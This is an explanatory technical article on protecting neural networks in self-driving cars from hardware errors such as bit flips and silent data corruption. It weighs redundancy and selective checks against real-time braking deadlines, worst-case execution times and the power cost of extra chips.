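# Protecting neural networks from hardware errors under real-time deadlines in autonomous systems

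## Deadlines, hardware errors and redundancy

A self-driving car's computer runs neural networks on data from cameras and other sensors several times a second, and uses the results to steer and brake. A result can arrive too late, or it can be wrong because of a chip error during the calculation. The usual protection against chip errors is to repeat some of the work and compare the answers, but this takes time and makes late results more likely.

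Suppose a camera delivers an image (a frame) every 100 milliseconds, and the car must finish processing each frame before the next one arrives. If the necessary computation takes up to 92 milliseconds, the slack, which is the time left before the deadline in the worst case, is 8 milliseconds. That is rarely enough to run the whole network again, but it may be enough to check a few of its steps. The designers have to choose which checks to run based on where an error would do harm and what each check can catch.

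### From camera image to brake command

A neural network is a long calculation done in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies a block of input numbers by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. The first layer's input is the image. Training fixes the weights before the car goes on the road. An inference is one run of the trained network, from input to answer.

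Most research on hardware errors concerns convolutional networks, the type that Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues set out to protect in *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each sum is the value of one neuron, and all the sums from one filter form a feature map, which might have high values wherever the image contains a vertical edge. In a network that classifies objects, the last step turns the final sums into confidences that add up to 100%, such as 83% for car, 11% for truck and smaller values for the other classes.

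The network's output passes through several more programs before it moves the car. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe one arrangement of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which two chains of programs run in parallel. The localisation chain works out where the car is, with a deadline of 20 milliseconds. The perception chain, on a 100-millisecond timer, finds the objects around the car and tracks them by matching them to the same objects in earlier frames. Both chains feed the planning software, which sets a path and a speed. Control software on a 30-millisecond timer converts the plan into commands for the steering and brakes. For example, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, perception supplies a position, tracking adds a direction and a walking speed, planning selects a lower speed for the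 car, and control sets the brake pressure.

The brake command can be late even if every program in this chain meets its own deadline, because the delays add up. Yano and Azumi therefore treat timing as a property of the whole path from sensor to brake. Not every car divides the work this way. *SlackDrive* (2026) uses as its main example a newer kind of driving model that reasons about the scene, predicts what happens next and chooses an action in a single inference. Such a model has fewer intermediate results for an engineer to inspect.

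### Late answers and worst cases

In a hard real-time system, a late answer counts as a failure even if it is correct, whereas in a soft real-time system it loses some value but is still useful. A navigation screen that redraws half a second late annoys the driver, but a brake command that late may come after the collision. The distinction also determines what the software does with a computation that has missed its deadline. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) compares a "hard" policy, which drops the overdue work and so frees the processor for newer data, with a "soft" policy, which lets the work finish.

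Driving has hard real-time deadlines, but engineers often build driving systems with soft real-time parts. Autoware's programs exchange messages through ROS 2, a software layer common in robotics, which *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) classes as soft real-time. Yano and Azumi accept that such a system will occasionally miss a deadline, and they rely on a separate fail-safe emergency stop that has to work even when the normal software is failing.

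The slack depends on which execution time the engineer subtracts from the deadline. Suppose the work in the opening example usually takes 60 milliseconds but takes 92 on one frame in a thousand. The average is close to 60, which suggests 40 milliseconds to spare before the 100-millisecond deadline. If the engineer fills 30 of them with checks, the slow frame finishes after 122 milliseconds, and at ten frames a second the car misses a deadline about once every 100 seconds. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) start from the same point when designing a camera system that maps the occupied space around a car. Braking for a pedestrian requires an answer before the deadline on every frame, which a low average does not guarantee.

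The relevant figure is the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest a computation can take on given hardware. It is hard to obtain for the processors that run neural networks. A graphics processor (GPU) rearranges its work while running, slows down when hot and competes with other programs for memory. Que and colleagues therefore hold that engineers can measure its execution time but cannot put a firm upper limit on it. More objects in the scene can also mean more work. In practice the WCET is often the longest observed time plus a margin. Yano and Azumi argue that this estimate can still fall short of the true worst case, while a single fixed bound for all conditions becomes far too pessimistic.

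*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a standard speed test for in-car computers, scores a system by the time within which it completes 99.9% of its inferences. A stricter percentage would need many more samples, and the designers wanted the test to take about a day rather than weeks. At ten frames a second, the remaining 0.1% is one frame every 100 seconds.

### Soft errors, permanent faults and silent corruption

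A chip stores every number as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. A soft error is a temporary fault that changes a value but leaves the chip undamaged, so the next calculation on the same circuit comes out right. At ground level, the causes include neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from radioactive traces in the chip's own materials (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024, *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*). A particle that strikes the wrong spot can turn a 0 into a 1. A brief dip in the supply voltage can also cause an error.

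A permanent fault is a defect in the circuit itself, from manufacture or wear, and it may not cause an error every time the circuit is used. DSHR's Blog's *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes an account by Facebook engineers of a processor with one bad core. That core always returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, which is 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. The machine's logs showed no errors, and the engineers found the fault only because files had gone missing from a database. Google found the same kind of defect in its own servers. Govindaraju (2021) points out in *Cores that don't count* that most software is written on the assumption that a processor either works or stops, and that these processors had passed their manufacturing tests.

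Faults can be classified by their effect on the output, whatever their cause. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the categories of the Open Compute Project, an industry group. A fault is benign if the output stays the same. If the hardware detects a fault, it may be able to correct it; if it can't, the program can at least stop. In silent data corruption (SDC), the output is wrong and there is no crash or warning. Both soft errors and permanent faults can cause SDC. According to Meta (2025), silent corruption in data centres, often from silicon defects, is now much more common than bit flips from cosmic rays. It is less clear whether this holds for cars, because their chips, workloads and temperatures are different, but it is a reason not to design for particle strikes alone.

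### One flipped bit, two outcomes

A neuron early in the network might have a correct value of −5, stored as an eight-bit integer. In the standard binary notation for signed numbers, this value is written 11111011.

Suppose a soft error flips the third bit from the right, changing the value from −5 to −1. Many layers end with the ReLU activation function, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Both −5 and −1 become zero, so the next layer receives the same input as it would have without the error, and no later check could detect that the error occurred.

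If the error hits the leftmost bit, which carries the sign, the value becomes 123, close to the largest number that eight bits can hold in this notation. ReLU lets it through, so the next layer multiplies its weights by 123 instead of zero, and the error enters the sum of every neuron that takes input from this one. The error may still fade. *Special Session*, a survey of fault-tolerant deep learning by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022), attributes the natural tolerance of neural networks to activation functions, to pooling layers (which condense neighbouring values, for example by keeping only the largest) and to the fact that the final answer is often a ranking, whose order moderate changes leave intact.

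Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate the last step with the car from above, which the network classifies as a car with 83% confidence and a truck with 11%. One error lowers the car to 58% and raises the truck to 36%, so the answer is still "car". Another error swaps the original figures, so the network reports a truck with 83% confidence, and nothing in the output shows that this is wrong. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) give a worse example in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, where a truck is misclassified as a bird. Planning software may not brake for a bird on the road ahead, which could cause a collision.

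Mahmoud and colleagues count an error as silent corruption only if it changes the top-ranked class. This rule is sensible for a classifier but narrow for a driving network, which also outputs positions and sizes. An error that shifts a pedestrian's estimated position a metre to the side is dangerous even if the label is right. Modelling an error as a single flipped bit is also a simplification. In the permanent faults that Tung and colleagues simulated on a GPU, most of the altered values had several wrong bits.

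### Why codes protect memory but often not arithmetic

A well-established way to protect memory is to store one or more extra bits with each piece of data, computed from the data by a fixed rule. The simplest rule is parity, which uses one extra bit to record whether the number of ones is odd or even. If a single bit flips, the parity no longer matches, so the hardware can detect the error but not locate it. An error-correcting code (ECC) uses several extra bits, each covering a different selection of the data bits. The pattern of mismatches identifies the flipped bit, and the hardware flips it back. Mahmoud and colleagues note that processors for safety-critical systems typically have ECC or parity on their large memories, including those that hold a network's weights and intermediate results.

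This works because data should come out of memory exactly as it went in. Arithmetic is supposed to produce a new number, and the old check bits do not describe it. Zuo, Ma and colleagues, in *Tolerate Silent Data Errors with Coded Computation*, state what a code would need in order to survive a calculation *F*:

F(encode(X)) = encode(F(X))

A code can protect a computation only if computing on the coded data gives the same result as computing first and encoding afterwards. For example, a system might store 3 and 5 with their sum, 8, as a check, and 1 and 2 with their sum, 3. Adding the two sets position by position gives 4 and 7 with a check of 11, which is correct because 4 + 7 is 11. Multiplying them position by position gives 3 and 10 with a check of 24, but 3 + 10 is 13, so the check fails even though no error occurred. The weighted sums inside a layer preserve the check as addition does,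 so a kind of checksum can protect them, as a later section explains, but ReLU does not preserve it.

Control logic is even harder to protect with a code. These circuits determine which operation runs, on which data, and where the result goes, so there is often no sum to compare. Tung and colleagues describe faults that stop a calculation from running, leaving the output memory with its initial zeros. ECC does not detect this error because the memory has stored the zeros correctly. Codes also tend not to cover latches, the small storage cells that briefly hold values as they move through the arithmetic circuits. Li and colleagues consider latches the remaining weak point once the larger memories have ECC. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some GPUs at ByteDance kept miscalculating despite ECC-protected memory, and that ECC error counts did not help identify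 them.

### Copies, whole and partial

The general way to handle errors in arithmetic and control is to run the same computation more than once. Duplication runs two copies and compares their results. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, so the system still has to recover, for example by rerunning the computation or using the previous frame's result. Triplication runs three copies and takes a majority vote, so the correct result is available at once even if one copy is faulty.

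With duplication, the engineer has to reserve time for comparing the outputs and responding to a mismatch, because an error found one millisecond before the deadline leaves no time for a rerun. Triplication needs no such reserve as long as only one copy fails, but it requires running a third copy on every frame, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong.

Where the copies run also affects which errors a comparison can catch. Two runs in succession on the same circuit will expose a soft error, because the fault has passed by the second run. A permanent fault can corrupt both runs identically, leaving no mismatch to detect. Catching it requires different hardware, or at least a different part of the chip. But separate hardware can produce mismatches even without a fault, because computers round the results of fractional arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order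 can give slightly different totals. Zheng and colleagues had to fix the order of operations before they could treat a mismatch between two GPUs as evidence of a defect.

Full redundancy runs every part of the network at least twice and compares the results. Partial protection applies duplication or another check only to selected layers, parts of layers or inputs. An engineer might triplicate the two layers in which errors do the most damage and leave the rest unprotected. Mahmoud and colleagues propose two finer-grained versions. One duplicates selected filters, so only their feature maps are computed twice. The other runs the network once and repeats the inference only when the two highest confidences are close, because a small error could then swap them. Each version will miss some errors outside the protected part, so the engineer needs to know how many of those would change the output.

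## Setting the deadline and measuring the time left

A car keeps moving while its computer works, which leaves less distance for braking. The deadline therefore depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the distance to the obstacle. The slack also depends on the worst-case time for the necessary computation, which is harder to establish.

### From stopping distance to deadline

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* when a stationary obstacle appears at distance *d*. If the brakes take hold after a time *t*, the car has covered a distance of *vt* by then. It then slows down at a constant rate *a*. Braking lasts *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so it takes up a further *v*²/(2*a*). The car stops in time if

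vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

and the longest delay it can afford is

t ≤ d/v − v/(2a)

Firm braking on a dry road slows a car by roughly 6 metres per second every second. At that rate, the braking distance is 16.1 metres from 50 km/h and 92.6 metres from a motorway speed of 120 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car going 2.4 times as fast needs almost six times the distance to brake.

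Only part of the time *t* is available for computation. A camera that takes ten frames a second may have taken one just before the obstacle appeared, so up to 100 milliseconds can pass before the next frame shows it. The brakes also need time to build up pressure, assumed to be 150 milliseconds in the table below. The deadline is the time that remains, counted from when the camera captured the frame.

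| Speed | Distance to obstacle | Time until the brakes must take hold | Left for computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 25 m | 643 ms | 393 ms |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 355 ms | 105 ms |
| 50 km/h | 20 m | 283 ms | 33 ms |
| 120 km/h | 120 m | 822 ms | 572 ms |
| 120 km/h | 105 m | 372 ms | 122 ms |
| 120 km/h | 100 m | 222 ms | none |

The deadline is very sensitive to distance. Each extra metre adds 72 milliseconds at 50 km/h and 30 milliseconds at 120 km/h. The deadline is just as sensitive to the road surface. If rain reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², the braking distance from 50 km/h grows to 24 metres, and the car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian 21 metres away, however fast its computer is. Computing time therefore decides whether the car stops in time only within a fairly narrow range of distances, between those where it cannot stop anyway and those where it has time to spare.

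Within that band, a late answer can cause a collision. If a car would have stopped just short of an obstacle, delaying its brakes by another 100 milliseconds means it reaches the obstacle with a distance of 0.1*v* still to brake. Its speed on impact is then √(2*a* × 0.1*v*), which is about 15 km/h for the car in the city and 23 km/h for the one on the motorway.

The distance *d* also depends on the network, since the car can react only to what the network recognises. In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) studied this by comparing two versions of an object detector, using a real car and a dummy pedestrian that moved out in front of it. The fast version recognised the pedestrian from 40 metres away, and the slower, more accurate one from 72 metres. At 7 m/s (25 km/h), the car needed 7.66 metres to stop with the fast detector and 11.14 metres with the slow one. Only the fast detector would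 therefore let the car stop in time for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, though by these figures either would be good enough at 12 metres, the distance used in the experiment. At 17 m/s (61 km/h), the car needed 43.43 metres to stop with the fast detector, which is more than the detector's 40-metre range.

These numbers imply a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s² and response times of about 0.07 and 0.57 seconds. With the slow detector, the car would then need about 52 metres to stop from 17 m/s, well within the 72 metres at which it detects the pedestrian. An engineer who switches to a smaller network to leave time for error checks should therefore find out how much detection range the car loses.

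### Where the 100 milliseconds come from

Research on driving computers often assumes a deadline of 100 milliseconds. The usual source is *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, a 2018 paper by Lin, Zhang and colleagues. Regulators had set no figure, so the paper drew on studies of human drivers. A driver takes about 600 milliseconds to react when expecting an interruption and 850 when not. To avoid an accident, a typical driver needs 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator, 1.64 seconds to begin steering and 2.2 seconds to reach maximum braking. The fastest possible action by a human driver takes 100 to 150 milliseconds.

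Lin and colleagues argued that a self-driving car should react faster than any human, and so should process what it sees within 100 milliseconds. They also wanted the car to do this at least once every 100 milliseconds, in case traffic changes sharply between frames. Both figures matched published specifications from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Udacity, which had built a self-driving car.

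This makes 100 milliseconds a reasonable benchmark, but not a safety limit, because it doesn't account for speed or distance. The comparison with humans also slightly favours the computer, because a driver's reaction time runs from the event to the movement of a foot or hand, whereas the 100 milliseconds exclude the wait for the next frame and the delay in the brakes. Under the table's assumptions, the brakes take hold after 350 milliseconds in the worst case, which is still far quicker than a typical driver. At 50 km/h, that is soon enough to stop before reaching an obstacle 21 metres away, but not one 20 metres away.

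A deadline for results differs from the fault-tolerant time interval, which limits how long the car may take to detect a fault and react to it. A later section covers that interval.

### Deadlines that change with the scene

Since the permissible delay depends on the traffic, several groups have proposed calculating it as the car drives. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) does this separately for every vehicle and pedestrian around the car. It starts with a delay of one second and checks whether the car could still avoid a collision by braking hard. To pass, the car must stay within the available distance and end up no faster than the road user in front of it. If it would fail either condition, the method shortens the delay by 33 milliseconds and checks again, repeating until both are met. The method also allows for the several frames that perception software needs before it accepts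 a new object as real. The shortest permissible delay among the road users in a camera's view determines how often the car must process that camera's frames.

Hsiao and colleagues tested nine scenarios on a three-lane road. In one, the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary obstacle, and traffic on both sides means the car can only brake. To avoid a collision, the car needed to process 2 frames a second at 20 mph and 6 at 40 mph. When it followed another vehicle at 70 mph, less than one frame a second was enough. Their method required somewhat more than these minimums, which is appropriate for a safety method, but across all scenarios it required at most 32 frames a second in total from three cameras, or 36% of the 90 that the standard system processes.

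That leaves a great deal of processor time for other uses, but there are two reasons not to take all of it. The calculation covers only road users the car has already detected, so a child behind a parked van does not shorten the deadline until a camera picks up the child. Processing fewer frames can also make detection worse. In *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026) cut the rate from 30 frames a second to 5 and found that the system detected a noticeably smaller share of objects when the car was steering sharply or when pedestrians were walking close by.

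A second proposal comes from road tests by the self-driving company Pony.ai. Its cars were Level 4, meaning that within limited conditions they drive themselves without relying on a human to take over. In *Safety Score*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues define a response-time window θ for each moment: the time until the car would come too close to another vehicle if both kept their present speed and acceleration. They then score the computer's actual response time *t* for that frame:

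score = k × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)]

Here α and β reflect how the two vehicles are moving. The factor *k* is larger when *t* exceeds θ (0.1 in the paper's example) than when it does not (0.05), so a late response does more harm than an equally early one does good. In the road tests, most emergencies occurred when the response came after the window had closed, and making an already timely response faster did little for safety. A check that delays the response but keeps it inside the window should therefore reduce safety only slightly.

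Gog and colleagues' system, D3, adapts the software to a changing deadline. A central policy sets an overall deadline based on the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles, and divides it among the programs in the chain. A program with less time can switch to a faster network. If it still misses its deadline, it passes on what it has, for instance an updated version of its previous result, and the programs after it are notified that they have less time. Over 50 kilometres of difficult driving in a simulator, D3 reduced collisions by 68% compared with the way existing robotics software runs such programs.

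These methods are vulnerable to hardware errors because they calculate the deadline from the output of the perception software. If a silent error makes a pedestrian vanish from that output, the calculated deadline becomes longer when it should be short. A cautious design would therefore keep a fixed deadline, based on the tightest situation the car has to handle, for the driving computation and essential checks. This work would have to finish within that deadline even in quiet traffic, but the car could then use any extra time for additional checks.

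### Measuring the worst case

To measure execution times, the engineer records when the camera captured each frame and when each program started and finished work on it. The main processor usually hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result, so a timer that covers only the hand-over can show a fraction of a millisecond for a network that takes 40 milliseconds. To measure the full time, the program must wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the timer.

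The measurements should come from the car's own computer, at the temperature it reaches on a hot day and with all its other programs running. They should also cover heavy traffic and near-accidents, where the longest response times tended to occur in the Pony.ai tests. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the longer account of those tests, reports that perception took 74% of the computer's response time, mostly to process data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Some programs with a low average time had a high maximum. In one case, an SUV crossed a junction that the test car was about to enter. The car recognised the SUV just in time to brake hard, and Zhao and colleagues judge that at a higher speed the car would have hit it.

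A test on quiet roads would miss these slow frames, in which a late result is also most dangerous. Gog and colleagues used recordings from Baidu's Apollo cars to show how the surroundings can slow perception. The program that recognises traffic lights chooses between cameras and runs several networks on each possible light, so its running time depends on the camera and on how many lights are in view. As a result, the slowest 1% of perception times were at least 3.3 times the average.

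Like an average, a high percentile can mislead. Lin and colleagues recommend using the 99.99th percentile, the time within which 9,999 of 10,000 frames finish, or the worst case. At ten frames a second, the one frame in 10,000 that takes longer comes about every 17 minutes. The percentiles of separate programs also can't be added to get the percentile for the whole chain. If two programs each exceed 30 milliseconds on 1% of frames, their combined time may exceed 60 milliseconds on 1% of frames or almost never, depending on whether the same scenes slow both down. It is safer to measure the whole chain from camera to brake command, and to use the separate figures to see how much time each program takes.

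If each frame has probability *p* of an overrun, the chance of seeing none in *n* frames is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. A test with no overruns therefore rules out only higher rates than this with 95% confidence. The Pony.ai tests covered about 200 hours, and a clean record over that time would still be compatible with one overrun every 67 hours of driving. This calculation assumes that overruns are independent and that the test resembles later driving. Slow frames tend to come in clusters, so the real uncertainty is greater. The margin in the WCET has to cover this uncertainty, and there is no formula for how large it should be.

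Gog and colleagues point out that the worst-case running time in a driving system can be so far above the average that scheduling for it leaves the processor idle most of the time, when it could be running more accurate networks. This is a real drawback, but the car could use the idle time on most frames to check for hardware errors and skip those checks on slow frames.

One late frame can delay others. The lidar on the Pony.ai cars delivered data every 100 milliseconds. Once processing took longer than that, the response time of the whole computer rose much more steeply, because the unfinished work delayed both the next frame and the programs waiting for the result. If every frame takes 110 milliseconds to process and a new one arrives every 100, the tenth result comes 90 milliseconds later than it would without the backlog. The system then has to drop frames to catch up. An error check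 that adds only a few milliseconds can therefore cause much longer delays and dropped frames if it pushes the processing time just past the interval between frames.

### When several networks run together

A driving computer usually runs several networks at once, such as one to find objects, one to find lanes and one to mark which parts of the image are road. When they share a GPU, the time one network takes depends on what else is running. The GPU runs each network as a series of small programs called kernels. According to Liu and colleagues, the GPU cannot interrupt a kernel that is already running, so urgent work has to wait. A network that needs 40 milliseconds on its own will take 46 if it has to wait 6 for another network's kernel, and longer if this happens repeatedly.

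An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that separate GPUs do not solve the whole problem. They ran three networks on three GPU cards, sent them more than 4,800 street images at 30 frames a second, and combined the three results for each image using ROS, the robotics software layer on which Autoware also runs. Combining the results was delayed by much more than the variation in the networks' running times could explain. The delay came from the queue of waiting images, which the software handled in several parallel threads, some of them working on outdated images. A considerable share of images were 10 to 15 frames old when a network started processing them. At 30 frames a second, that is a delay of between a third and half a second, several times the usual deadline, and measuring the network alone would miss all of it.

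Liu and colleagues address this by processing fewer pixels. Their system picks out the frames that differ enough from the previous ones, crops them to the regions that matter, and predicts the positions of objects in the frames it skips. This cut the delay in combining results by a factor of more than 2.6, and its variation by a factor of more than 2.3. But cropping can make it harder to get a reliable WCET. One of their object detectors, Faster R-CNN, enlarges small images before processing them, so some small crops required more computation than larger ones. Another detector, SSD, converts every image to the same size, so it always does the same amount of computation. A detector with a fixed input size is easier to plan around, even if it is slower on average.

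Repeating part of a network on a shared GPU can delay the other networks too, so the engineer has to measure how much time a check adds to the whole chain when everything is running. The schedulability tests in a later section address whether all the tasks on a processor can then meet their deadlines together.

### How long current driving models take

Many newer models that plan a path from camera images in a single inference are vision-language-action models, which can also write a short text about the scene. One of them, the open model Alpamayo 1.5, has 10 billion weights. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured its response time at 717 milliseconds per answer on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU. Encoding the images took 87 milliseconds, feeding them to the language part 165, writing the text 272, and working out the path 193.

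FlashDrive, their modified version, needs 151 milliseconds on the same GPU. Each answer uses four successive frames, three of which were already processed for the previous answer, so FlashDrive reuses the stored results and processes only the newest frame. A small network drafts several tokens (words or parts of words) of the text at a time, and the large model keeps those consistent with its own predictions. FlashDrive also skips four of the eight steps that refine the path, and stores most weights in 4 bits each. The average error of the best of six predicted paths rose only from 0.77 to 0.84 metres. In a simulator, the car had fewer collisions than with the original model but was in the wrong lane more often.

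Running time depends on the hardware as much as the method. On the Jetson Thor, a compact computer for machines such as robots, the original model took 3,770 milliseconds and the faster version took 944. Even the faster version takes about 1,500 milliseconds to generate six candidate paths for the car to choose from.

These times also vary with the scene. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the earlier Alpamayo 1 takes longer the more text it writes. In Alpamayo 1.5, before the changes, each token took about 18 milliseconds, so a text of 32 tokens instead of the usual 16 would add nearly 0.3 seconds. Limiting the length of the text would cap this part of the WCET. The time also varies with FlashDrive's drafting, which saves less time in scenes where the large model rejects more of the draft. Jeon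 and colleagues cut the time of Alpamayo 1 by up to 69%, mainly by writing one text for all candidate paths instead of one for each. But their timings are averages over 100 runs of a single scenario on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer, so they are of little use for estimating the worst case.

*AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits its model into a part that interprets the scene and a part that chooses the action. On an RTX 5090, a desktop GPU, these parts take 80 and 37 milliseconds, or 117 in total. If the action part reuses a stored interpretation, choosing a new action takes only 37 milliseconds. Two rival models that Huang and colleagues tested on the same GPU took 430 and 7,683 milliseconds.

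The 37 milliseconds don't include the interpretation, which still has to run from time to time and will compete with the action part if both use one GPU. The answer also relies partly on old data. In Huang and colleagues' test, the stored interpretation was one second old, and the average error of the planned path barely changed, from 0.322 to 0.324 metres. But that test compared planned paths with recorded drives, most of which are uneventful, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a pedestrian who appeared half a second ago. The action part also receives the current images, which should help. If the deadline starts when the sensor captures its data, the answer's age has to be measured from the oldest data it depends on.

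Reusing stored results can also make hardware errors last longer. When a model computes everything afresh for each frame, a soft error in its intermediate results normally disappears with that frame. If the error corrupts a stored result, it can affect every answer until the model replaces that result, which could take three more frames in FlashDrive and about a second in AutoMoT. It might therefore be worth using some of the time saved by reuse to check the stored values.

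*AUGUstus* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most relevant figure for a car. Its model took 83 milliseconds per answer on a real vehicle in a preliminary test in Guangzhou, and 73.6 milliseconds on an H800, a data-centre GPU. The model is trained to produce a path and then describe the important objects around the car, but on the road it skips the description. A version that writes the description first scored the same on a driving benchmark but took about 4.6 seconds.

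| Model | Hardware | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 717 ms |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 151 ms |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | Jetson Thor (embedded) | 944 ms |
| AutoMoT, everything recomputed | RTX 5090 (desktop) | 117 ms |
| AutoMoT, stored interpretation | RTX 5090 (desktop) | 37 ms |
| AUGUstus | H800 (data centre) | 73.6 ms |
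| AUGUstus | test vehicle | 83 ms |

The models can't be ranked by this table because the hardware differs so much. FlashDrive takes 184 milliseconds on an RTX 5090 and about five times as long on the Jetson Thor. If AutoMoT slowed down by the same factor, which is only a rough guess, it would need about 600 milliseconds on the Thor, or 190 with a stored interpretation. These are also ordinary running times, and the worst cases will be longer. AUGUstus takes 83 milliseconds on the test vehicle, which would leave 17 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond deadline. The engineer still has to subtract a margin for slow frames and the time for any work not included in the 83 milliseconds. A faster GPU would leave more slack but need more power and cooling.

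### An illustrative time budget

A simpler car makes the engineer's choices easier to follow. It uses a conventional chain of programs with one moderately sized network that detects objects. All its figures are illustrative:

| Item | Time |
|---|---|
| Deadline, from image capture to brake command | 100 ms |
| Everything except the network, worst case | 45 ms |
| Network, worst case | 40 ms |
| Slack | 15 ms |

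The 45 milliseconds cover reading out the camera, preparing the image, tracking, planning, control and the messages between these programs. Both worst-case figures include a margin and come from measurements with the whole system running.

The slack is small compared with the figures used to calculate it, so modest errors in those figures change it a lot. If the true WCET of the network is 44 milliseconds instead of 40, the slack drops from 15 milliseconds to 11, a loss of more than a quarter. If the other programs also take 10% longer than estimated, only 6.5 milliseconds remain. Checks that take the full 15 milliseconds would then make the car miss its deadline by 8.5 milliseconds on the slowest frames, which are likely to be those in heavy traffic.

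If the estimates are right, the car has time to repeat at most 15 of the network's 40 milliseconds of work, or 37.5%. It can repeat somewhat less in practice, because comparing the results and responding to any mismatch also take time. Running the whole network again on the same processor would bring the total to 125 milliseconds, 25 milliseconds over the deadline.

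## What full redundancy costs

Running the example network a third time on the same processor would raise the total time from 125 to 165 milliseconds, against a deadline of 100. A second processor would avoid most of the delay, but the manufacturer would have to buy one for every car, and the car would have to power and cool it.

### Copies one after another

The processor also has to keep up with the camera, whatever the deadline. A task's utilisation of the processor is its execution time divided by the interval at which it repeats. A 40-millisecond network that runs every 100 milliseconds has a utilisation of 40%. Two copies raise this to 80%, and three to 120%. If the other programs run on a different processor, a car that could wait 130 milliseconds for its answer could use duplication. Three copies cannot run on one processor however long the deadline is, because the processor would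 fall another 20 milliseconds behind with every frame.

With duplication, a third run could settle a mismatch, but the answer would then take 165 milliseconds, as with triplication. An engineer who allows time for only two runs therefore needs a fallback, such as the previous frame's result.

### Copies side by side

The copies can run at the same time if each has its own chip. The table compares the options for the example car, excluding the time needed to compare results.

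| Arrangement | Total with a 40 ms network | Longest network that meets the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 85 ms | 55 ms |
| Two copies in sequence | 125 ms | 27.5 ms |
| Two copies in sequence, third run after a mismatch | 165 ms | 18.3 ms |
| Three copies in sequence | 165 ms | 18.3 ms |
| Two chips | 85 ms | 55 ms |
| Two chips, both rerun after a mismatch | 125 ms | 27.5 ms |
| Three chips | 85 ms | 55 ms |

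Two chips can detect an error within the deadline, but the example car then has no time to rerun the network. It needs three chips to get a correct answer from the current frame.

The comparison also has to wait for the slower chip. If each chip is independently late on one frame in 1,000, at least one is late on about one frame in 500. A three-chip system is late less often, because the vote can go ahead as soon as two results agree. A crowded scene will often slow all the chips at once, so the real rates are closer to that of a single chip. The chips must also work on the same camera frame, or their results will differ even without a fault.

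*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) reports that duplicating the circuits takes at least twice the chip area, and triplicating them at least three times. Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Suppose each inference reads 1 gigabyte of weights and intermediate results from a memory that delivers 50 gigabytes a second. Reading takes 20 milliseconds for one copy and 40 for two copies that share the memory, however fast their arithmetic circuits are. The designer can give each copy its own memory, or fetch the data once and send it to both. The shared fetch saves bandwidth, but an error in the shared data reaches both copies, which then agree on the wrong answer, so a code such as ECC has to protect that data.

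A second computer also produces heat. Lin and colleagues argue that a driving computer has to be in the passenger cabin, because temperatures elsewhere in a car can reach 105 °C. A computer that draws 1 kilowatt, such as one with a main processor and three GPUs at full load, would warm the cabin by 10 °C in a minute without extra cooling. A car's air conditioner uses about 77 watts to remove 100 watts of heat, so every 100 watts of computing requires about 177 watts from the car.

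Lin and colleagues conclude that the whole system, including storage and cooling, draws almost twice as much power as the computer alone. By their figures, storing a detailed map of the United States takes about 110 watts. Cooling the computer and the storage takes roughly another 850, which brings the total for a 1-kilowatt computer to nearly 2 kilowatts. In a Chevrolet Bolt, an electric car, the computer alone cuts the driving range by 6% and the whole system cuts it by 11.5%. A duplicate computer would not need a second map, but with its cooling it would still cut the range by roughly another 10%.

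That is a large penalty, but its size depends on how much power the first computer needs. SemiAnalysis reports that the housing of Tesla's HW4 driving computer, which contains two chips, is rated at 160 watts. If the second chip accounts for half of that, powering and cooling it takes about 140 watts, which reduces the Bolt's range by less than 1%.

### The price in accuracy

With only one chip and a fixed deadline, an engineer can still run full copies by choosing a smaller network. In the example, the network would have to finish in 27.5 milliseconds instead of 40 for duplication, or 18.3 for triplication, and slightly sooner in both cases to leave time for the comparison. A network that does less computation usually recognises less, as the faster detector did in the braking experiment by Gog and colleagues. A later section gives accuracy figures for redundant networks under a 200-millisecond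 deadline.

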